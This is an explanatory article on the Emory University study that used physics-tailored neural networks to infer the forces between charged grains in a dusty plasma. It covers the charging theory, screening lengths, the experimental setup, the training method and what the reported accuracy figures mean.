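# What the Emory machine learning study changed in dusty plasma theory

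## What was reported in April 2026, and what is a dusty plasma?

A dusty plasma is an ionized gas that contains small charged solid grains as well as ions, electrons and neutral gas. It occurs in Saturn's rings and in the machines that etch computer chips, and physicists make it in the laboratory to study how large numbers of charged objects move together. The grains mostly repel one another, and physicists usually describe this repulsion with a few simple rules. In April 2026 the science news site ScienceDaily reported that an artificial intelligence model from Emory University in Atlanta had overturned long-held assumptions about dusty plasma.

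The Emory team's findings conflict with two common assumptions about dusty plasma. The team found that larger grains carry more electric charge, but often not in proportion to their radius. Physicists had commonly assumed that a grain twice as wide carries twice the charge. The team also found that the force between large grains reaches further than the force between small ones. The plasma between two grains weakens the force between them, and the weakening gets stronger as the grains move apart. The usual assumption is that the distance over which the force fades depends only on the plasma, not on grain size.

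Both findings come from one paper by Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025), *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Two of its four authors are Justin Burton, who runs the laboratory where the experiments took place, and Ilya Nemenman, a theoretical biophysicist who works on collective motion. The other two, Wentao Yu and Eslam Abdelaleem, were graduate students at Emory during the project. They filmed plastic grains drifting in a plasma and trained neural networks to infer the forces the grains exert on each other from their motion alone.

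### From preprint to headline

The result was two and a half years old by the time of the April coverage. Yu and colleagues posted their first preprint on 8 October 2023 and a revised version, titled "Learning force laws in many-body systems", on 10 September 2024. Yu's doctoral thesis on the same work, *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning* (2024), followed that autumn. The preprint was revised again on 9 April 2025, and this version has the same title as the journal article, which PNAS published on 31 July 2025.

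Emory News published the press release *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* the same month, and most of the later coverage is based on it. Carol Clark wrote the release and also has the byline on a lightly reworded version, *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in the Fourth State of Matter*, which the website SciTechDaily ran on 21 February 2026. ScienceDaily also reissued the release in April. Neither reissue reported any experiment beyond those in the PNAS paper.

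The real news about the paper that spring was its Cozzarelli Prize, which the National Academy of Sciences announced on 10 March 2026. The prize goes each year to six PNAS articles, one from each of the academy's broad classes of science. The editorial board chose the six from more than 3,600 research articles, and the academy scheduled the ceremony for its annual meeting in April. Emory's notice, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026), is dated 12 May, which is why some accounts place the prize in that month. The award may have helped revive the story, though the February reissue came before the announcement.

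The work received new funding on 22 July 2026, when the US Department of Energy gave Burton and Nemenman one of 278 first-phase awards in its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. According to Emory News' *Emory receives U.S. Genesis Mission award to speed discovery through AI* (2026), they want a tool that can analyse plasmas of very different sizes, from 2,000 particles in a laboratory to shock waves from exploding stars. This research is still planned, so it adds no evidence on either of the two rules.

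The word "overturned" was ScienceDaily's. In the 2025 release, Nemenman told Emory News that some common theoretical assumptions about the forces "are not quite accurate" and that the charge rule "is not quite right". Clark's own text in the release is blunter and refers to "wrong assumptions". The prize citation describes charge measurements that depart from theoretical predictions. The paper's abstract is firmer than Nemenman's remarks and reports "large deviations from common theoretical assumptions".

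The team itself claims large discrepancies, so the website did not simply inflate a small claim. But a large departure from a simple rule does not necessarily refute the theory behind it, particularly if the theory was not meant to apply under the experiment's conditions. There is also earlier evidence for the rule. In a 2004 review for Physics Today, *Dusty Plasmas in the Laboratory, Industry, and Space*, Merlino and Goree wrote that experiments had verified that a grain's charge rises in proportion to its diameter. To understand what the Emory result did to this charge rule, we need to know how the conditions differed, and first what happens inside the chamber.

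### Gas, ions, electrons and grains

Most of the gas in a laboratory dusty plasma carries no charge. The Emory chamber holds argon at a pressure of 0.5 to 1.5 pascals, roughly a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A radio-frequency voltage on a metal disc, the electrode, knocks electrons off some argon atoms, leaving positive ions. Based on the pressures and ion densities Yu and colleagues give, fewer than one atom in a million is an ion at any moment. The neutral atoms slow moving grains, much as air slows a ball, and they also collide with ions.

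The experimenters usually shake between ten and twenty plastic spheres into this plasma. The spheres come in three diameters, about 8, 9.5 and 12.8 micrometres, and the smallest are about as wide as a red blood cell. They are large for dusty plasma particles, which usually measure between about 10 nanometres and 10 micrometres (Merlino, 2021, *Dusty plasmas*). Below, "grain" means one of these solid particles, as distinct from an ion or electron.

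Grains become negatively charged because electrons move much faster than ions. In the Emory plasma, the electrons have a temperature equivalent to more than 10,000 degrees, while the ions and neutral gas are only a few hundred degrees above absolute zero. An electron is also some 73,000 times lighter than an argon ion. Electrons therefore move at hundreds of kilometres a second and strike a new grain far more often than ions do, and many of them stick. As negative charge builds up, the grain repels further electrons and attracts ions until the two arrive at equal rates. The charge on the Emory grains settles at around 10,000 electrons' worth.

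A grain's charge changes with its surroundings. An ion in an ordinary plasma generally keeps its charge, but a grain that drifts into a region with fewer electrons or faster ions will gain or lose charge until the flows of ions and electrons onto it match again. The charge on a grain of a given size therefore depends on how ions and electrons reach it. A theory of charging has to make assumptions about that, which is why the charge rule needs testing.

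Irving Langmuir probably saw the effect first. In a 1924 speech he described how tiny tungsten droplets altered an electric arc, which he attributed to electrons attaching to the droplets. For decades, dusty plasma was mainly a subject for astronomers. Interest grew in the early 1980s, after the Voyager 2 spacecraft photographed dark, nearly radial "spokes" turning with Saturn's B ring. New spokes formed in as little as five minutes, and as Merlino and Goree explain, gravity alone cannot move material that quickly. Electric and magnetic forces could move fine charged dust that fast, and Christoph Goertz and Greg Morfill showed that such dust would hover about 80 kilometres above the plane of the rings.

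A few years later, the same kind of system was found in chip manufacturing. Chip makers had been losing silicon wafers to dust, which they blamed on handling the wafers in air. In 1989 Gary Selwyn of IBM shone a laser into a plasma reactor to measure the gases inside it, and the beam lit up clouds of particles hanging above the wafers. The particles had grown in the plasma. They stayed suspended while the power was on and fell onto the wafers when it was turned off.

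On the Moon, by contrast, sunlight appears to charge the dust by driving electrons out of the grains. The electric field near the ground then lifts some of the dust, and Apollo astronauts reported a glow on the horizon that turned out to be sunlight reflecting off it. Grains that lose electrons this way can become positive, so the grains in a dusty plasma are negative under laboratory conditions like Emory's and some natural ones, but not everywhere.

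Physicists took up Selwyn's discovery quickly because it gave them a plasma in which they could see individual particles. Nobody can follow single ions in an ordinary plasma, so researchers rely on statistical averages. Dust grains are large enough to scatter laser light, heavy enough to move slowly, and far apart. *Multi-Particle Tracking in Complex Plasmas Using a Simplified and Compact U-Net*, a paper on locating grains in camera images, gives the typical spacing as more than 100 micrometres, many times the width of a grain. An ordinary recording can therefore show where every grain goes, and the Emory method depends on such a record.

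### The sheath and the ion wake

The plasma sheath, a thin layer above the electrode with a strong electric field, keeps a plastic sphere from falling through the near vacuum of the chamber. The electrode becomes negatively charged for much the same reason as a grain does, because hot electrons reach it so easily. In the Emory experiments it settles between −5 and −15 volts. The field pushes the negatively charged grain upwards, and this push gets stronger towards the electrode. The grain therefore levitates where the push equals its weight, about 4.2 millimetres above the electrode.

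Gravity and the electric field balance at a grain's resting height. Both are about a hundred times stronger than the other forces on the grain, so if it is disturbed, it bobs up and down around that height about 25 times a second. It moves much more freely sideways. The collection of grains spreads over an area about 10 millimetres square but is only about 1 millimetre thick.

Heavier grains float lower in that layer. A sphere 12.8 micrometres across weighs about 1.65 billionths of a gram, roughly four times as much as one of 8 micrometres. At the same height it also carries more charge, but less than four times as much, both under the old rule and in the Emory measurements. The field that can hold up the small sphere is therefore too weak for the large one, which sinks until it meets a stronger field. The team could not weigh individual grains in flight, so they used each grain's average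 height as a stand-in for its size.

The electric field that pushes the grains up also pulls the positive ions down. The ions are moving at more than 2 kilometres a second when they reach the grains, and Yu and colleagues compare the flow to a river. Each negatively charged grain attracts the passing ions and bends their paths inwards, so they bunch together just downstream. This creates a small region of extra positive charge below the grain, called the ion wake. The wake's position depends on the direction of the flow. In a sheath above a lower electrode, the ions travel only downwards, so the wake stays below the grain. *Ion wake-mediated dust interactions under PK-4 conditions* (2026), a theoretical paper on another dusty plasma experiment, describes how extra ions collect on both sides of the grain when the electric field keeps switching direction.

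When wakes are present, a grain is repelled by its neighbour's negative charge and attracted, more weakly, to the positive region beneath that neighbour. If one grain floats slightly lower than another and off to one side, the lower grain is close to the upper grain's wake and is pulled towards it, while the upper grain is much further from the lower grain's wake. The forces between the two grains are therefore not equal and opposite, and physicists call such forces non-reciprocal. Newton's third law still holds, because the streaming ions carry the momentum that seems to be missing.

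The wake also makes a grain's force fade faster with distance. Close to the grain, the force on a neighbour comes mainly from the grain's own negative charge, but farther away the wake's positive charge cancels some of that force. How much faster the force fades may depend on the size of the grain that made the wake.

Large and small grains are also hard to compare because they rest at different heights, and conditions change steeply with height in the sheath. In one pair of grains that the team examined, the force more than doubled when both moved down by 200 micrometres, mostly because their charges grew. Heavy grains rest lower than light ones, so a difference in charge between a large grain and a small one could come from their sizes or from the different plasma around them. Yu and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to measuring the effect of size, and they argue that methods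 which study grains only near their resting positions cannot overcome it.

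## What did the standard theories say about charge and force?

Large and small grains rest at different heights, so a fair test of the effect of size needs a prediction for two grains at the same height. Physicists usually get that prediction from orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory, which gives the charge on one grain, and the screened Coulomb (Yukawa) force, which gives the repulsion between two. Both can be derived in a few lines, and the derivations show where a grain's size matters and where it cancels out.

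### The charge on one grain

OML theory began as a way to interpret measurements from a metal probe in an ionized gas. Tang and Delzanno (2015), in *Orbital-motion-limited theory of dust charging and plasma response*, trace it to Langmuir and Mott-Smith, who worked out how such a probe collects charge. A dust grain behaves like a probe with no wire attached, so its voltage settles where the electron and ion currents onto it cancel.

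Let d be the grain's diameter and V its voltage relative to the plasma, which is negative. The electrons have the ordinary thermal spread of speeds at a temperature Tₑ, which physicists call a Maxwellian distribution. The grain repels them, and this cuts the current by a factor exp(eV/kTₑ), where e is the size of an electron's charge and k is Boltzmann's constant. For nₑ electrons of mass mₑ per unit volume and a grain with surface area πd², the electron current is

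Iₑ = −πd² · e nₑ · √(kTₑ/2πmₑ) · exp(eV/kTₑ).

The grain attracts ions, so it catches some that would otherwise have flown past. Take an ion of mass mᵢ approaching at speed v along a line that would miss the grain's centre by a distance b. Conservation of energy sets its speed vₛ at the surface: vₛ² = v² − 2eV/mᵢ, which is larger than v² because V is negative. Conservation of angular momentum means that an ion that only just grazes the grain has vb = vₛd/2. Combining the two gives

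b² = (d²/4)(1 − 2eV/mᵢv²).

Every ion aimed closer than b hits the grain. Averaging over ions with a thermal spread of speeds at temperature Tᵢ gives the ion current:

Iᵢ = πd² · e nᵢ · √(kTᵢ/2πmᵢ) · (1 − eV/kTᵢ).

The grain stops charging when the two currents add up to zero. Both contain the factor πd², which cancels and leaves

nₑ √(Tₑ/mₑ) exp(eV/kTₑ) = nᵢ √(Tᵢ/mᵢ) (1 − eV/kTᵢ).

The grain's diameter cancels out of this equation. The voltage that solves it, called the floating potential, depends on the temperatures and masses of the electrons and ions and on the ratio of ion density to electron density. A grain twice as wide has four times the surface area and collects four times as many electrons and ions, so it settles at the same voltage.

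An isolated sphere holds a charge proportional to its voltage and its diameter, as any spherical capacitor does:

q = 2πε₀dV,

where ε₀ is the permittivity of free space, a constant of nature. (The main text of the 2024 preprint by Yu and colleagues has q and V the wrong way round in this formula, but its supplement prints it correctly.) A grain 10 micrometres across at −3 volts has a charge of −1.67 × 10⁻¹⁵ coulombs, or about 10,400 electrons.

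Since V is the same for every grain at a given place, q is proportional to d. The mass of a solid sphere grows as d³, so q is also proportional to m^(1/3), and the charge exponent p is one third. Emory's largest grains are 1.6 times as wide as its smallest, so at the same height they should carry 1.6 times the charge.

The size of V depends on the plasma. Physicists often give plasma temperatures in electronvolts, each equivalent to about 11,600 degrees. With electrons at 1.4 electronvolts and stationary argon ions at room temperature, the balance equation gives about −3.7 volts. Streaming ions are harder for the grain to collect, so if they arrive at 1.8 kilometres a second, a typical speed for ions entering a sheath, the corresponding equation gives about −5.4 volts. If the electron density then drops to a tenth of the ion density, V returns to about −3 volts. The same 10-micrometre grain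 could therefore hold about 19,000 electrons in one part of a chamber and 10,000 in another.

OML theory therefore predicts that a grain's charge varies with the temperature and density of the plasma. An experiment would contradict the size rule only if grains in the same surroundings had charges that weren't proportional to their diameters.

OML theory had done well in Burton's laboratory. Yu, Cho and Burton (2022), in *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas*, measured the charge on pairs of equal grains from their small random movements. For their plasma, OML theory with streaming ions predicted 16,600 to 19,200 electrons on a grain 9.46 micrometres across and 22,500 to 26,000 on one of 12.8 micrometres. They described the agreement with their measurements as excellent. But the comparison mainly tested the overall amount of charge. The two sizes floated at different heights,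 and the uncertainty in electron temperature alone shifts each prediction by about 7 per cent either way.

### The force between two grains

A negative grain repels nearby electrons and attracts nearby ions, so a cloud with a net positive charge forms around it. From far away the cloud hides most of the grain's charge. To calculate how fast the force fades, physicists start with Poisson's equation, which links the electric potential φ around the grain to the surrounding charge:

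∇²φ = −(e/ε₀)(nᵢ − nₑ).

They then assume that the potential disturbs the plasma only slightly. Far from the grain both densities equal n. Nearer to it the electron density becomes n(1 + eφ/kTₑ) and the ion density n(1 − eφ/kTᵢ). Putting these into Poisson's equation gives ∇²φ = φ/λ², with

1/λ² = (ne²/ε₀)(1/kTₑ + 1/kTᵢ).

The length λ is the Debye length. For a small grain of charge q₁, the solution at a distance ρ is

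φ = (q₁/4πε₀ρ) exp(−ρ/λ),

which is the ordinary potential of a point charge multiplied by a factor that shrinks with distance. The slope of this potential, multiplied by the charge q₂ of a second grain, gives the force:

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) exp(−ρ/λ), with A = q₁q₂/4πε₀.

At a separation of one λ, shielding removes about a quarter of the force that two bare charges would exert. At two λ it removes about 60 per cent, and at five λ about 96 per cent.

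The standard theories treat λ as a property of the plasma alone, because its formula contains the plasma's density and temperatures and nothing about the grains. The grains' charges appear only in A. Larger grains should therefore repel each other more strongly at every distance, but the force should fade over the same length as it does for smaller grains.

The colder particles dominate the Debye length because they respond more readily to a weak field. For their chamber, Yu, Cho and Burton calculated a Debye length of 160 to 260 micrometres, set almost entirely by the ions. In a sheath, though, the ions move too fast to gather round a grain and shield it well. Yu and colleagues therefore expected λ to be close to the value for electrons alone, which was 1 to 2 millimetres in their experiments. The two estimates differ by nearly a factor of ten, but neither depends on grain size.

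The formula also has experimental support. *Complex (Dusty) Plasmas*, an account from the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics, describes an experiment in which researchers sent pairs of microspheres into head-on collisions in the sheath of an argon plasma. A screened Coulomb force described their horizontal repulsion well, and the team saw no sign of attraction. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve over the distances they covered, but it does not show that a pair of larger grains would have the same λ.

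### What a sheath does to the charge

OML theory assumes that ions reach the grain without colliding with gas atoms and, in its basic form, that the plasma does not flow past the grain. It also assumes that the electrons have a Maxwellian distribution of speeds. The grain must be much smaller than the Debye length and far enough from other grains to charge as if it were alone, and it must absorb every electron and ion that hits it. A laboratory sheath violates several of these conditions, but the size rule can still hold when one of them is violated.

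The grain's diameter is the only length in the balance of currents, so the charge stays proportional to the diameter under any change that adds no other length, even one that alters V a great deal. Streaming ions add a speed and a shortage of electrons adds a ratio of densities, but neither adds a length. Douglass, Land and colleagues (2011), in *Dust particle charge in plasma with ion flow and electron depletion*, included both effects in a computer model of the region above an electrode. V varied strongly with height but did not depend on grain size.

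A model by Douglass and colleagues resolved a disagreement between two experiments. In one, a rotating electrode made the gas carry the grains around, and the researchers concluded that grains become more negative closer to the electrode. In the other, a centrifuge pressed the grains downwards, and the researchers concluded that grains become less negative closer to the electrode. The model showed that a grain's negative charge rises to a peak and then falls as the grain descends into the sheath. The charge grows at first because the ions speed up and the grain catches fewer of them. Further down, electrons become scarce and the charge shrinks. The two experiments had apparently sampled opposite sides of the peak.

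The rotating-electrode experiment also shows that height can badly distort a comparison of grain sizes. At a pressure of 4 pascals, grains 12 micrometres across carried 19,500 electrons and grains 20 micrometres across carried 60,300, a 3.1-fold difference in charge for a 1.67-fold difference in diameter. Ignoring the difference in height would give a charge exponent of about 0.74, more than twice the standard value. The researchers attributed the large difference in charge to the change of V with height. In the model, the charges of the two sizes differed by a factor of only 1.81 to 1.86, which is in the right direction but accounts for well under half of the excess over 1.67. The model also could not handle pressures as low as 4 pascals, and Douglass and colleagues ran it at 20.

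Estimates for a single grain vary just as much. *The origin of large amplitude oscillations of dust particles in a plasma sheath* (2019) puts the charge at about 10,000 electrons at the edge of the sheath, 35,000 at the grain's resting height and 60,000 to 70,000 in the middle. It suggests that electrons released from the electrode could make grains more negative than OML theory predicts. By 2011, Douglass and colleagues had already called it "clearly not valid" to apply OML theory with values from the main body of the plasma. They were criticizing the value used for V, and did not settle whether grains of two sizes at the same height would share the same V. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing grains at equal heights.

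### Collisions with gas atoms

Collisions introduce a new length, the average distance an ion travels before it hits an atom. *Effects of collision enhanced charging on dust crystal* (2021) gives this distance in argon as 7 millimetres divided by the pressure in pascals. Yu and colleagues list pressures of 0.75 to 1.2 pascals for their five experiments, so the distance is about 6 to 9 millimetres. This is hundreds of times the width of a grain, but collisions may still be too important to ignore.

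Even rare collisions matter, because an ion that has one near a grain is unlikely to escape. A fast ion can take an electron from a slow argon atom as they pass. The fast particle leaves as a neutral atom, and the slow atom becomes an ion where the grain's attraction is strong. It lacks the energy to escape, so it orbits the grain until further collisions bring it to the surface. The grain thus collects more positive charge than OML theory predicts and ends up less negative. Goree (1994), in *Charging of particles in a plasma*, already listed ion trapping among the effects that the basic theory leaves out.

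A common correction adds a term to the ion current. Write u for −eV/kTᵢ, the energy an ion gains by falling to the grain divided by its thermal energy. The bracket (1 + u) in the OML formula then becomes

1 + u + 0.1(λᵢ/ℓ)u²,

where λᵢ is the Debye length of the ions alone and ℓ is the distance between collisions. At 1 pascal, with temperatures and densities like Emory's, λᵢ/ℓ is only about 0.03. But u is more than 100, so the extra term raises the ion current by almost 40 per cent. The charge falls by much less, around 9 per cent, because a small drop in voltage lets in many more electrons. These figures are for ions that do not stream. Fast ions in a sheath are harder to trap, so the effect on Emory's grains is probably smaller.

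The diameter does not appear in the corrected bracket either, since λᵢ and ℓ are both properties of the plasma, so charge stays proportional to diameter. In *Ionization equation of state for the dusty plasma* (2019), however, collisions make the ion current grow as the cube of the grain's radius, while the electron current still grows as the square. A larger grain then collects proportionally more ions and settles at a weaker voltage, so its charge grows more slowly than its diameter. By the same reasoning, Yu and colleagues expected collisions to push p below one third. Some of their exponents are well above one third, which these collision models cannot explain.

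In simulations that Gatti and Kortshagen reported in *Nanoparticle charging in weakly ionized gases*, the charge did not consistently rise or fall as the pressure changed. A few collisions help ions reach a grain, but at high pressure constant collisions slow their approach. Yu, Cho and Burton pointed out that corrections for collisions usually leave out the streaming of the ions, and their chamber had both collisions and streaming ions.

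Measurements at higher pressure differ much more from the theory. In *Towards a microscopic theory of particle charging*, Bronold, Fehske and colleagues (2009) analysed a 9.4-micrometre plastic grain that carried 6,800 electrons in helium at 102 pascals, about a hundred times the Emory pressure. For the plasma conditions they list, OML theory gives about 13,000 electrons.

Bronold and colleagues thought collisions were only part of the explanation. They questioned whether every electron that hits a grain sticks to it, and proposed a model in which electrons settle briefly on the surface and can leave again. In this model charge is not proportional to radius, and it seemed to fit measurements on grains in neon at 50 and 100 pascals better than a straight line did. But nobody had measured the temperature of the grains, so the team chose a temperature that matched the charges, which makes the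 fit less convincing. The model also failed completely in an argon sheath for grains wider than 10 micrometres, which include the largest in the Emory study.

The other omissions look less serious for the Emory experiment. A fuller version of the capacitor formula multiplies the charge by one plus the ratio of the grain's radius to the Debye length. This adds 1.5 to 4 per cent for Emory's grains, too little to change the exponent noticeably. OML theory also overlooks some ions that turn back before they reach the grain. Delzanno and Tang (2016), in *Comparison of dust charging between Orbital-Motion-Limited theory and Particle-In-Cell simulations*, compared a revised version of the theory with simulations that include this effect. The charges agreed to within 20 per cent, even for grains ten times as large as the Debye length, though only for grains at rest in a plasma without collisions.

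Neighbouring grains can also affect a grain's charge. Goree noted that a dense cloud takes up so many electrons that too few remain to charge each grain fully. At the densities measured in the Emory laboratory, twenty grains with 10,000 electrons each would hold at most about a tenth as much charge as the free electrons in the volume the grains occupy. But a single neighbour can have a local effect. In *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma*, Howe, Matthews and colleagues (2026) cite simulations in which a grain's position relative to its neighbours alters its charge and the shape of its ion wake.

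### Where the screened force breaks down

The derivation of the screened Coulomb force requires eφ to be much smaller than kTᵢ. At the surface of a grain at −3 volts, in a plasma with ions at room temperature, eφ is more than 100 times larger than kTᵢ. For a grain with 10,000 electrons and slow ions, the condition fails within roughly 0.2 millimetres of the grain, about one Debye length. The ions in that region do not respond in proportion to the potential, so the simple formula for λ does not apply.

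Theorists knew this well before the Emory work, though they disagreed about how much of the formula remains valid. According to *Shielding of a small charged particle in weakly ionized plasmas* (2010), the screened form still works reasonably well within a few Debye lengths of a grain, provided an effective screening length replaces the Debye length. *Collisional Effects on Nonlinear Ion Drag Force for Small Grains* (2013) calls the approximation "totally unjustified" for strongly charged grains and reports that numerical solutions look little like the screened form. It also criticizes studies that had supported the approximation for giving all the ions the same energy. According to both papers, the Debye length is the wrong length to use when a grain disturbs the ions strongly.

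Streaming ions shield a grain's charge less well, and they form a wake that makes the force depend on direction as well as distance. The grain also absorbs ions from the surrounding plasma, which leaves a potential that, far away, falls off as 1/ρ², much more slowly than an exponential.

By 2022 the Emory laboratory was already measuring λ. For pairs of equal grains, Yu, Cho and Burton obtained 1 to 2 millimetres, roughly ten times the Debye length they had calculated. They considered this reasonable because other researchers had found screening lengths 5 to 15 times the Debye length. Adding a simple wake to the force changed their values for charge and λ by only about 10 per cent, but the wake matters least when grains float at nearly the same height, as both did in each pair. They wrote that the link between λ and the Debye length was "not well understood", particularly in a sheath.

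The corrections for strongly charged grains are another reason to doubt that λ depends only on the plasma. A larger grain carries more charge, so it disturbs the ions more strongly. The effective screening length could therefore grow with grain size even without a wake, although fast ions in a sheath would weaken this effect.

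## How did the team infer forces from the motion of the grains?

A grain's acceleration depends on the total force on it. In a cloud of moving grains, that total includes a push or pull from every neighbour, the forces that hold the cloud together, and drag from the gas. The Emory team filmed such clouds and trained neural networks to split each grain's acceleration into these three parts. They then used the part due to the neighbours to work out the grains' masses and charges and the effective screening length λ.

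### Keeping the grains moving

The 2022 method of Yu, Cho and Burton used the small random movements of one or two grains, so it gave the forces only near the places where the grains rested. To measure how forces changed with distance in the new study, Yu and colleagues needed grains that kept passing one another at many distances and heights. With fewer than about nine grains, the cloud tended to settle into a rotating crystal, in which neighbours stay about the same distance apart.

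A magnet kept the larger clouds moving. According to Yu's thesis, the team put a neodymium magnet 7.5 centimetres wide inside the electrode, producing a field of about 0.04 tesla where the grains floated. The field deflected the ions as they streamed down, and the swirling ions dragged the grains around. In one recording the grains circled about twice a second. An aluminium ring on the rim of the electrode kept them from drifting off the side. Yu calls the magnet a unique feature of these experiments and leaves open whether such a weak field affects how the plasma shields a grain.

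The team analysed five runs, each with 9 to 18 grains. The 15-grain run included five spheres 8 micrometres across, and the 18-grain run included five that were 9.46 micrometres across, alongside larger ones. The team mixed sizes because their model can handle grains of different sizes.

A single camera above the chamber records where the grains are horizontally, but not how high they float. To get the height, the team spread a laser beam into a thin horizontal sheet and used a vibrating mirror to sweep it through the cloud 200 times a second. The camera took 20 frames during each sweep, each with the sheet at a different height. A grain lights up only when the sheet crosses it, so the frames in which it appears give its height. The team made the position more precise by comparing the grain's brightness across neighbouring frames and pixels. In the 2022 experiments, this method located grains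 to within about 4 micrometres horizontally and 16 vertically.

The tracking software also corrects for perspective. A grain that rises towards the camera appears to move away from the centre of the image, so without a correction its vertical bobbing would look like sideways motion. The software must also keep track of which grain is which, because the networks treat each grain individually and a mix-up would make the inferred forces wrong. The 15-grain recording lasts 49.4 seconds and contains nearly 9,900 positions for every grain.

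### Three networks for three kinds of force

The analysis starts from Newton's second law, applied to the horizontal motion of each grain. For grain i it reads

aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼnᵢⱼ + fᵢ,env − γᵢvᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the grain's acceleration and vᵢ is its velocity. The first term adds up the forces from all the other grains. In it, fᵢⱼ is the force that grain j exerts on grain i, divided by the mass of grain i, and nᵢⱼ is the horizontal direction from j to i. The second term is the force from the surroundings, again divided by mass, and γᵢ is a drag coefficient. Everything is divided by mass because the team could get accelerations from film but could not weigh the grains.

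A neural network is a flexible formula with many numbers that training adjusts until the output matches the data. The team used one network for each of the three terms and trained them together.

| Network | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair force | Horizontal distance between two grains, the height of each, the size label of each | Strength of the force of one grain on the other, divided by mass |
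| Environment | A grain's horizontal position, height and size label | Horizontal force from the surroundings, divided by mass |
| Drag | A grain's size label | Drag coefficient |

The team did not know each grain's mass, so in its place they used the grain's average height over the whole recording as a size label. The pair network receives both this label and the grain's height at each moment, so in principle it can separate the effects of a grain's size from those of its height in the sheath.

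The three networks are small. Their layer sizes imply about 3,300 adjustable numbers in total, and training takes two to three hours on a desktop computer. Their exact design seems to matter little. Yu tried 64 units per layer in the pair network and found that 32 worked as well. One of the mathematical functions in the other two networks was originally a typing error, and Yu kept it after finding that it performed as well as the intended one.

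Restricting each network's inputs keeps it from fitting forces that another network is meant to model. The pair network receives the distance between two grains but not their positions in the chamber, while the environment network receives a grain's position but no information about its neighbours. Without this division, many different combinations of forces could add up to the same acceleration.

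Even so, the networks cannot separate every force. Suppose every pair of grains repelled each other with a force proportional to the distance between them. Together, these forces would push each grain away from the centre of the cloud. If the centre stayed still, the environment network could produce the same push. Any part of the pair force that changes slowly over long distances is therefore hard to distinguish from the forces that confine the cloud. Yu and colleagues consider their pair forces accurate only for separations below 1.2 millimetres.

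### What the team built in

Burton, Nemenman, Yu and Abdelaleem met weekly for more than a year to decide on this structure, Nemenman told Emory News. They built much of the physics into it before training. The forces between grains act in pairs and add up. The horizontal part of each force points along the line between the two grains and does not depend on where the pair is in the horizontal plane. Drag is proportional to speed. Grains with the same size label behave identically under the same conditions.

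Training determined everything else about the forces. The pair force could attract or repel and vary in any smooth way with the grains' separation, heights and sizes. The force one grain exerted on another did not have to equal the force it received in return. The team did not build a screened Coulomb formula, an ion wake or a rule linking charge to size into the networks. They also did not fix the form of the forces that confine and rotate the cloud.

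This freedom is the networks' main advantage over two other methods. One common method searches a library of candidate formulas for the combination that best fits the data. Yu notes in the thesis that this works very well on simulated data whose true equations are in the library, but that the laws behind a real experiment may not be in it. The laboratory's 2022 method learned from simulated grains and so depended on how realistic the simulations were, whereas the new networks learned directly from the recordings.

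Assuming that forces act in pairs could still cause errors. If a grain's charge depends on where its neighbours are, as in the simulations that Howe and colleagues cite, the force between two grains also depends on where a third one is. The pair network can then learn only the average force over the arrangements that occurred. Yu and colleagues expect such effects to be small.

The networks infer only horizontal forces, so the environmental forces in the model cannot include gravity, which acts vertically. Emory News is wrong to give it as an example. The environment network represents horizontal electric fields and the drag of the swirling ions. Gravity matters only indirectly, by helping to set the height at which each grain floats.

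### Getting acceleration from noisy positions

Training compares the networks' total force with the measured acceleration, but the camera records only positions. Calculating acceleration directly, from how the change in position varies from frame to frame, greatly magnifies small errors. In its simulation, the team assumed a tracking error of 5 micrometres. With that error, three successive positions 5 milliseconds apart give an acceleration that is off by about 0.5 metres per second squared. A grain circling 2 millimetres from the centre twice a second accelerates at only about 0.3 metres per second squared.

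The team avoided this with a technique called the weak form. It uses a smooth weight function w, which is zero at both ends of a short time window and has zero slope there. A simple example is w(t) = (1 − t²)² between t = −1 and t = 1. Integrating by parts twice gives

∫ẍ w dt = ∫x ẅ dt,

where x is position and each dot stands for one derivative with respect to time. The left side is a weighted average of the acceleration. The right side contains only the measured positions and the second derivative of w, which is exactly 12t² − 4 in this example. Nobody has to differentiate the data.

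The team's window was 16 time steps, or 0.08 seconds. With the same 5-micrometre tracking error, the error in the averaged acceleration is roughly 0.005 metres per second squared, about a hundredth of the earlier figure. The networks' forces go through the same averaging before the comparison. The drag term needs velocity, which the team handled in the same way, with a single integration by parts. Yu and colleagues describe the weak form as necessary to the method. They also reduced the influence of very large errors during training, since these often come from faulty tracking.

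The averaging also prevented the team from inferring vertical forces. A grain bobs up and down about 25 times a second, so it completes two full oscillations within one window and its vertical acceleration largely averages out. Horizontal motion is slow enough that the averaging does not remove it.

### What "99 per cent accuracy" means

To test the networks, the team cut each recording into ten consecutive parts. They trained the model on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every part once. This produced ten versions of the model for each run.

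The score is R², the share of the variation in measured acceleration that the model reproduces:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared accelerations).

In the April 2025 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues list the runs as follows. The last column is a calculation from R².

| Grains | Pressure (Pa) | Typical vertical motion (mm) | Typical horizontal motion (mm) | R² on test data | Typical error in acceleration |
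|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.96 | 0.9949 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.9921 | 8.9% |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.082 | 1.14 | 0.9912 | 9.4% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 2.24 | 0.9919 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 0.033 | 1.38 | 0.9963 | 6.1% |

"Typical motion" is the standard deviation of a grain's position, averaged over all the grains in the run.

Nemenman told Emory News that the team can describe the forces "with an accuracy of more than 99%". This evidently refers to R². An R² of 0.99 means that the squared errors add up to 1 per cent of the total, so the typical error is the square root of that, or 10 per cent. The paper's supplement makes the same conversion. The team's errors of 6 to 9 per cent are larger than the quotation might suggest, but still impressively small for a cloud of interacting grains.

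R² also measures only the sum of the three terms, so it would stay high even if two of the networks had errors that cancelled. Yu's thesis opens with the example of ancient astronomers, who predicted the planets' positions accurately using a model that stacked circles upon circles and put the Earth in the wrong place. The score therefore shows that the model predicts motion well, but the team needed other evidence that each force was right.

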